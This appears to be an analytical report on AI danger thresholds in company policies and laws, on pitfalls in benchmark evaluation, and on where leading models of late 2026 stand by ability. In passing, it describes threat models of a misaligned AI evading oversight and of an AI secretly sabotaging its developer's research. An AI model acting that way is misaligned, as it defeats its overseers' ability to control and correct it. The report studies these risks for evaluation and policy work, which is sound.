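| Automated AI research | could replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or AI research doubles the pace of progress | Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | could replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |
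| Misaligned AI | people rely on it heavily, it has wide access, and it has a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge | no set threshold | understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its undermining human control |

Few of these are single points on a two-axis chart. Anthropic's two thresholds for weapons depend on who is using the AI, because the AI must be at a higher level to help more capable attackers. The first threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The second concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, and to help them the AI would have to do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world.

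Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how people use the system. A model could cross it without becoming more capable if the company gave it more access and relied on it more. This is close to Aguirre's third axis. The threshold requires only a "moderate" capacity for subterfuge, which suggests that Anthropic wouldn't want to wait for a model that is highly skilled at deception.

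Anthropic and OpenAI both define their thresholds for AI research by how much progress speeds up, but Anthropic's is a doubling and OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up. In Anthropic's example, a year of ordinary progress brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in all. At double the pace, a year would bring two ninefold gains, which multiply to an 81-fold gain. If both companies used the same baseline, a company that had just doubled its pace would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but would still be well short of OpenAI's.

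Anthropic has now declared its threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes a financial filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company said it had decided this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In a safety document published a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't itself meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Counting expected doublings is sensible for a warning, since a benchmark trend shows acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check the forecast because Anthropic hasn't published it, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models.

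Anthropic has also changed its thresholds for AI research and new weapons, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on the updates. These changes may be reasonable, because the first thresholds were guesses about systems that didn't exist yet. But a claim that a model "crossed the threshold" is clear only if it gives the threshold's date and version.

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is the clearest case of a danger level reached while people still disagree about whether AGI exists. In August 2026, the company couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra was at the Critical level, and it paused work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.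 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published between those two pieces, cites the Astra findings and the break-in at Hugging Face as signs of growing risk. Free Press Journal reports that the company also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

Crossing a threshold doesn't always have such definite consequences. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes of the more ambitious recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That worry is reasonable, but acting on it makes the threshold more a promise to take certain precautions than a point at which development stops.

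*Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google introduced tracked levels below its red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The next month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against both the tracked levels and the red lines for those weapons. The tracked levels give early warning of a spike, similar to the role Morris and colleagues want the floor to play. They are probably a more direct warning than the floor because they measure the dangerous ability itself, but they can't warn of a danger that nobody thought to list.

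### Where lawmakers draw theirs

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to a two-axis chart than any company's policy. It first sets a threshold for breadth, requiring a "general-purpose AI model" to display significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It then sets a threshold for level, under which a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The provider of such a model has extra duties, such as testing it for dangers and reporting serious incidents.

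Regulators can't easily measure either property, so both steps use computing power as a stand-in. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many. These thresholds don't decide every case. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, however much computing power its training took. A company can also argue that its model isn't dangerous despite exceeding the higher threshold, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

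Computing power is a convenient proxy because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, but it becomes less reliable over time. If methods became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, developers could match a model that took 10²⁵ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, the ability needed to meet the legal definition of high impact rises as the best models improve, so an ability that was dangerous in 2025 could fall outside the definition by 2030 and still be just as dangerous.

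The Act tests for generality first, so a model that fails that test never reaches the second step, however skilled it is. The Act's rules on systemic risk therefore cover the top right of the chart but not the bottom right, where a specialized pandemic AI would be. Other laws might still apply to such a system.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department to oversee the field.

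A ban on superintelligence would cover only the top right-hand corner of the chart, and by the time a system was clearly there, the ban might be impossible to enforce. Lawmakers can act earlier by listing precursors. But because AI's abilities are so uneven, today's models may already have a trait that lawmakers chose as an early sign of something much more powerful, which is the complaint in Reason's headline. Requiring several traits together would catch fewer harmless systems, but it would miss a system with one extreme and dangerous ability.

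In November Casar called a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement corresponds to recursive AI in the table of dangers, so the ban needs no definition of superintelligence. But it does need a rule for how much of the work people must still do, since AI already writes much of the code for its successors.

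## Checking whether a benchmark gain is a real one

Companies' danger thresholds and the two-axis chart both depend on test results, but a model's score can rise without a matching rise in the ability people care about. Anyone who plans to move a system to the right on the chart because its benchmark score rose should first find out what caused the increase.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks dealt with something whose definition is vague or disputed, such as reasoning, and only 16% used a statistical test to compare models. Without such a test, it is easy to mistake luck for progress. If two equally good models each have an even chance of answering each of 100 questions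 correctly, their scores will differ by five points or more about half the time.

Vaintrob followed up her chart with a quick list of ways in which benchmarks can mislead. The table turns the main ones into checks.

| Possible problem | What to check |
|---|---|
| The test leaves out hard parts of the real job | Do people who do the job accept a sample of the results? |
| Developers trained for the test | Did the model improve as much on similar tests that get less attention? |
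| Answers leaked into training | Does the model do as well on private or newly written questions? |
| The test's makers chose questions that older models failed | Does the gain hold between models that played no part in the choice? |
| All-or-nothing marking | How close did the failed attempts come? |
| Computing power, attempts or tools differed | Does the gain survive when both models work under the same conditions? |
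| Developers published only good results | How many versions did they test, and who decided what to publish? |

### What the test leaves out

Benchmark makers usually simplify a job so that a computer can mark it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models were beating people on a test of reading comprehension by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks. A more recent case is FrontierScience, a benchmark in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, its best model at the time, scored 77% on the olympiad-style questions and 25% on the research tasks. Somebody who saw only the 77% would have placed the model's research ability much too far to the right on the chart.

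The best-studied example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. An AI system gets a description of a fault and writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). Automated tests then check the patch. In a real project, a maintainer (a programmer who looks after the project) also has to accept it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the benchmark's automatic tests with maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counts a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model that gets 34% of its patches accepted has an adjusted score of 50%.

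On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the automatic test scores. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of these didn't fix the fault or broke another part of the program, while others worked but were badly written.

A benchmark score can rise without much more usable work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 problems in the study, and the newer Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but the share of patches that maintainers would accept hardly changed. Many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. That is some progress, though the nine extra passes could also be partly luck.

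It is less clear whether the gap between the automatic score and the maintainers' acceptance rate is widening. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release. On one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the automatic score.

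In *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller METR study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none of them ready to use. But they estimated that the four that had passed the tests needed only 26 minutes of repairs on average, while the original maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours over the tasks. A patch that passes the tests can therefore still need a lot of work, but a reviewer's verdict of "not ready" can also obscure how much useful work the patch contains.

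### Training for the test and leaked answers

Developers improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, so we should expect the fastest gains there.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some evidence that this has happened. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to past results on each of four measures, then checked which curve best predicted later results held out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines described these three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved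 two to three times as fast.

All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check. If it hasn't, recent gains have extended the models' coverage curves to the right without making them much taller.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress didn't speed up because developers haven't trained models to work under these limits. This fits the idea that part of the speed-up on other measures comes from training aimed at particular kinds of test. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

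Training a model to write code makes it better at writing code, so the gain is real, but it doesn't show that other abilities improved by the same amount. Rapid gains of this kind may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing. METR's November measurements show no slowdown yet, with horizons still growing about tenfold a year.

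A leaked answer is worse, because a model that has memorized a solution may have gained no ability. The problems in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions are public. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI said in February 2026 that leaks and design faults now make the benchmark less useful for measuring progress among the best models.

Leaks can also happen during a test. In METR's 2025 study, the agent found the human solution several times on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. METR noticed because it read through the runs, and it left the affected ones out of the results. A tester who looked only at the final scores would have counted them as successes.

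MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, has a related problem. AI systems must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, but they may have seen it in training because the programs are open source. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that early checks suggested memorization didn't account for most of the results, though the researchers couldn't rule out some effect. They keep three of the 25 programs private. If a model did well on the public programs and badly on the private ones, that would suggest memorization, but three programs are too few to provide strong evidence.

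### How the makers choose and mark the questions

Humanity's Last Exam has more than 3,000 expert-level questions on hundreds of subjects, and its makers kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's "deep research" agent answered 26.6% of them correctly, compared with roughly 9% for the previous leaders, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

Choosing questions this way can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally able models each know the answers to half of a large pool of questions, but not the same half. If the examiner keeps only the questions that model A got wrong, A will score 0%. B will score about 50% if what it knows is unrelated to what A knows. This bias probably doesn't explain all of the threefold jump on Humanity's Last Exam, but the older models' low scores are a poor measure of how far behind they were. Humanity's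 First Exam has the same bias.

All-or-nothing scoring can understate or overstate progress. On MirrorCode, a rebuilt program counts only if it matches the original's output on every test, including hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 56% of the programs, GPT-5.5 on 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 32%, but even the failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. A model could therefore go from passing 10% of a program's tests to passing 90% without gaining a point, then gain the full point by fixing the last few faults.

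Whether a benchmark should give partial credit depends on how people would use the output. An encryption program that garbles one file in ten is useless, but a set of biology tools may save an engineer weeks of work even if a few commands don't work properly. Publishing both all-or-nothing and partial-credit scores lets readers choose the one that fits their use.

### Unequal conditions and missing results

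The jump on Humanity's Last Exam was also between different kinds of system. The deep research agent could gather information and work on a question for 5 to 30 minutes, while o1 and R1 were plain models. Some of the gain came from the tools and the extra time. The gain is real for a chart of whole systems, but it is weak evidence of how much the underlying model had improved.

Extra attempts can raise a score just as much. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent tries 83% of the time. Unless both models had the same number of attempts, a rise from 30% to 83% might not reflect any improvement in ability.

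Spending limits matter for the same reason. According to The Decoder, software benchmarks often cap spending at $1 to $10 a task, even for jobs that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

Developers can also make their results look better by choosing which ones to publish. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released its Llama 4 models. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and luck typically moves each one's rating by 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, so a company that publishes only that rating will seem to have made progress.

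Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on its research are a different case, because outsiders can't tell what conclusion the missing evidence supports. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

### From scores to finished work

All these checks are laborious, so one alternative is to skip benchmarks and look at how AI does at real work. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on the research tasks that its own staff hand to AI agents. In October the agents completed, without any help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

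The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's summary with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
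|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The words "without help" matter because in an earlier set of figures, from September, OpenAI counted tasks as successful even if a person had stepped in along the way. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge the outcomes and left out any the agent couldn't settle, which may have removed some of the messiest work.

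OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Suppose agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks in both March and October. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 26% to 44%, even though the agents have not improved at either kind of task.

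Something like this may have happened. According to OpenAI's September figures, researchers used agents more for every kind of work between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, where the agents do best. But researchers also handed over longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the success rate for each kind of task in both months.

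Agents with a low success rate can still be useful. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. If it takes five minutes to see that an agent has failed at a three-hour task, an agent that succeeds half the time saves a lot of time. It saves much less when the work looks finished but contains mistakes that take hours to find, which TechRadar says still happens often enough for the agents to need close supervision.

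Outside the AI companies, the gap between activity and results seems wide. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. The 180% is the top of a range, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

The study doesn't show that the extra code was bad. The bottleneck may be deciding what to build, reviewing the code or persuading people to use the product. A low number of software releases is therefore weak evidence that a model can't code, but better evidence that coding ability alone doesn't make AI transformative.

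### Naam's case against the graphs

In his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses company data to argue against forecasts based on benchmarks. Among models that METR had tested, the time horizon at 80% success doubled with a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so forecasters can use a new model's index score to predict its horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

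Naam compares such predictions with what agents do inside companies. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long. The original forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, was more than 100 times too high.

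A constant gap would only delay the forecasts. Even a hundredfold gap would delay them by about two years, since it is less than seven doublings and METR's latest rate is one every 3.6 months. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is therefore more important. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

His data show that a time horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean 27 hours of an OpenAI researcher's work. The benchmarks could still be right about the trend, because much of the gap could come from differences in the people, the tasks and the chosen success rate.

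METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and on METR's own software such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the same ratio applies at OpenAI, it explains most of the 33-fold gap and leaves a factor of about two to seven unexplained. Naam acknowledges that newcomers are slower and says the difference could be as much as tenfold. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and people who run several agents at once may well delegate tasks that are unlikely to succeed, since they lose little if an agent fails.

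The 80% bar also makes the gap look larger. The agent from the section on measuring level has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of about 2 hours. If 15% of its tasks were impossible, because the request made no sense or a tool was broken, its 50% horizon would drop only to 6.6 hours, but its 80% horizon would fall to 24 minutes. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this problem, but the right correction is uncertain, and a small error in it makes a large difference.

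OpenAI's own percentages also suggest faster growth. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%). So at these fairly low success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. We can roughly estimate time horizons by treating the two groups as 3-hour and 6-hour tasks and fitting METR's S-shaped curve to each month's results.

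| Estimated horizon at OpenAI | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

These estimates rest on only two results a month, and the 80% figures come from extending the curves to tasks much shorter than any in either group. A change in the mix of tasks would also affect the estimates. Still, they suggest how both sides could be right. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate, while the 80% horizon barely moved. At 50%, METR's 27 hours is about eleven times OpenAI's 2.4 hours, a gap that familiarity with the code could explain by itself.

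On METR's benchmark, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If they really are growing at different rates in actual work, Naam has found something the benchmark doesn't show, which is that agents are taking on longer tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. If the 50% horizon at OpenAI also stalled over the next year while benchmark horizons kept doubling, that would be good evidence for his view. If the 80% horizon began to climb once companies had fixed their tools and learned to write clearer requests, the gap he found would look like a temporary adoption problem.

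For threat models, the relevant success rate depends on the consequences of failure. A criminal who can attack a hundred computer networks can tolerate 95 failures. An AI secretly sabotaging its developer's research would have to avoid detection every time, so even 80% reliability would be far too low.

### Scores that are too low

Benchmarks can also understate what AI can do, and for a chart meant to warn of danger that is the worse mistake.

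The most common cause of a misleading result is a test with too few hard questions. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* notes that METR's older task set had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A better model could therefore score only slightly higher. Adding harder tasks takes a lot of work: just timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled labor. Small gains near the top of a test are also easy to overlook. Going from 98% to 99% looks trivial, even though it halves the number of failures.

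Faulty questions further reduce the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. In January 2026 METR removed 15 of its tasks and revised 53, usually because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring was wrong. If 3% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly should score 97%, and one that scores 99% has probably seen the answers.

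A weak set-up has a similar effect. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools Anthropic and OpenAI built around their models. It argues that much of the improvement programmers noticed during 2025 came from these tools rather than from better models. If this is right, METR's horizons for that period understate what people could do with AI.

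METR similarly notes that each model in its comparison with maintainers had one attempt at a patch, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with code quality, so it doesn't treat the 24-point gap as a limit on the models' ability.

Spending limits can hide an ability completely. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimated the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. With a $10 cap, the model would have stopped after about 4% of that spending and scored zero.

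A test can also set a standard for AI that people don't meet. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people also fail more often as tasks get longer. If people and a model each finish 45% of 30-hour tasks, the model has matched them, but its 50% horizon is still under 30 hours. The post proposes measuring models against people's actual success rates. METR has put little weight on those rates because the people it tested had weak incentives to finish long tasks. They would probably have finished more with better incentives, so comparing models with them could make the models look better than they are.

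Finally, public charts leave out models that companies haven't released. Kinniment and colleagues measured only public models in METR's November update. According to 80,000 Hours, the three unreleased models in METR's report on Anthropic were better than anything the public had seen at the time. If public models are on trend at METR's latest rate of progress, a model finished 3.6 months before its release has about twice the time horizon of the best model that is public when it is finished.

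Leaving out internal models can also change the shape of the trend. The newsletter TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. That reading doesn't hold once the internal models are included. The title of a chart that covers only public models should therefore make that clear, and anyone using the chart to judge what AI companies can already do should assume the true position is somewhat further to the right.

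## A worked example: placing the leading models of late 2026

In early December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Their published results come from many different tests, and much of the newest evidence is for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version that OpenAI released on 3 September. Using these older results probably makes the placement below a little too low. Using the best public result for each ability raises the placement, because those results may come from different models.

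### Fixing the choices

The task list starts with the ten broad abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. It adds attention, metacognition and social ability, which Burnell and colleagues treat as separate faculties. The 13 abilities have equal weight. Practical skills such as programming are listed next to them but don't count towards breadth, because they draw on the same abilities and including them would count those abilities twice.

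The comparison group for the 13 abilities is adults with at least a secondary education or, for practical skills, adults who have the skill. The models may use their normal tools, and the list contains no physical tasks. An ability passes if the best public models probably match the median person in the comparison group.

### Mathematics

On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about linear operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space. For example, spinning a globe moves nearly every point in it but leaves the axis where it was. The axis is an invariant subspace, a smaller flat part of the space that the rule maps into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions, has an invariant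 subspace. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the answer is no and that the paper is only five pages long.

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a rebuild of the formal version, which passed three separate proof checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. This matters because mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a wider class.

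The result provides little direct evidence of what public models can do, because an internal Claude research model found the counterexample. The same is true of OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra produced that proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it.

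The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is better evidence. The conjecture held that if a function built from polynomials never flattens or folds space around any point, another polynomial function can undo it. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* describes how Levent Alpöge found the counterexample using Claude Fable 5, a few weeks after Anthropic released the model to the public. His formula disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions and leaves the two-dimensional case open.

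Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic, so this shows what a public model can do with an expert in charge. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) similarly reports that people still chose the problems and supplied the first strategies for the November results, which included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Not all of those people were professionals, however. A 16-year-old school student produced some of the smaller results with an AI pipeline she ran from her laptop.

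Famous solutions don't give a success rate, since nobody hears about the problems that models failed to solve. Counterexamples also suit models especially well, because a model can make any number of bad guesses as long as one good one can be checked. Test scores give partial evidence of the success rate. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems. So we can be very confident that the public models are above the 99th percentile of adults in mathematics, and fairly confident that on some problems they do better than any mathematician has.

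### Seeing, and getting easy things right every time

Humanity's First Exam is the best recent evidence on the low end of the profile. Kelly and colleagues began with AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, and sorted a pilot set of 500 prompts into 23 simple skills. They then wrote new prompts, each of which had to be easy to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong.

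The researchers put the prompts in 136 groups of four close variants. One prompt shows a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word. The models answer in a single exchange, without tools.

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try and could solve every group at least some of the time. Their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%, so a typical top model is unreliable on about 19 of the 136 groups. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model can do and what it does consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

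Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less there than on text. This fits *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which noted that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when someone described the pictures in words, because they could reason about the patterns but couldn't see them properly.

The exam keeps only prompts that some model has failed, so a second source is useful. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 short-answer questions in seven categories, from reading text in images to tracking objects. It also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that are easy for people.

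The models' dependable vision is therefore probably below that of the median adult. This is only moderately certain because the exam allows no tools, and a system that could enlarge part of a picture or run a program to count shapes might do better.

### Learning, memory and recall

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns something new by putting an AI agent into a small game with no instructions, where it has to discover the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard rules and 99.9% under another set-up.

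The two scores differ because of memory. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard test deletes the model's private reasoning after each move so that testers can compare models from different companies fairly. The other set-up lets Astra keep its reasoning, and there it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

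The chart places whole systems, so the higher score is the relevant one, and it puts on-the-spot reasoning at or above the median. This calls for a little caution, because the games are closed and follow fixed rules, and because the reported score has changed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the score was 98.6% in a draft OpenAI gave to journalists before the launch. Two Stanford researchers attribute such shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with small changes until the score peaks.

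A system may remember what happened earlier in a session but forget it by the following week. Khoja and Hiscott described GPT-5, which scored zero for long-term memory storage, as frozen after training. They thought this was the one gap that ordinary engineering wouldn't close. Current products often save notes between sessions, which helps with facts and preferences, but rereading notes isn't enough to learn a skill such as playing the violin.

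It is hard to say how much has changed since GPT-5. In August 2026, the official page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the same table for its frontier model. A newer model would need at least half marks for memory storage to reach 95% overall.

Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He has since said that newer models made him more confident. On present evidence, the leading models' lasting memory is probably below the human median, but confidence in this placement is low.

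Astra makes up fewer answers than GPT-5.6 Sol when recalling facts, but its measured rate varies widely between tests. In OpenAI's tests, the rate of made-up answers fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for Astra. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a fall from 92% to 51%. The two figures for Astra differ twelvefold, so they can't both describe how often it makes things up in ordinary use, and neither shows how people would do on the same questions.

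### The other abilities

GPT-5 already had nearly full marks for general knowledge and language. Khoja and Hiscott rated the working memory of 2025 models as at least equal to people's for text but worse for images and sound. On a test of remembering where things are in a space, GPT-5 scored 59.7%, below the human average. It was much quicker than people at reading and mathematics but slower at some tasks involving sound, pictures or a computer screen.

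Burnell and colleagues found few good tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social ability. ARC-AGI-3 now covers part of learning. The other three remain unrated here, which is safer than guessing them from a model's fluent conversation.

The practical skills are easier to test, but the results are harder to turn into percentiles. Business Standard reports that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor completed 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating whole workflows. These scores show progress, but we would need scores for skilled office workers on the same tasks to determine Astra's level.

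| Ability | Likely level | Confidence | Matches the median person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | above the 99th percentile | high | yes |
| Mathematics | above the 99th percentile; beyond any person on some problems | high | yes |
| Reading and writing | 50th to 99th percentile | fairly high | yes |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 50th to 99th percentile | moderate | yes |
| Visual processing | below the median when it has to be dependable | moderate | no |
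| Long-term memory storage | below the median | low | no |
| Long-term memory retrieval | below the median to well above it | low | open |
| Working memory | far above the median with text, perhaps below it with images | low | open |
| Auditory processing | around the median or below | low | open |
| Speed | far above or below, depending on the task | low | open |
| Attention, metacognition, social ability | no good test | none | open |
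| *Software with checkable results* | expert on well-specified jobs | moderate | not counted |
| *Finding and exploiting software flaws* | expert or better | high | not counted |
| *Office work on a computer* | uncertain | low | not counted |

These levels are judgements, because few of the tests report how a large sample of people did.

### Floor, typical level and spikes

Four of the 13 abilities pass at the median, two fail and seven are open, so the models' breadth at that level is between 31% and 85%. If the seven open abilities split evenly, it would be a little under 60%.

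The floor is below the level of an ordinary adult, because the models are weak at lasting memory and dependable vision. The typical level is roughly that of an ordinary adult. We can't be much more exact, because the middle ability in a ranking from best to worst is among those without good evidence. The spikes are in mathematics, knowledge and software.

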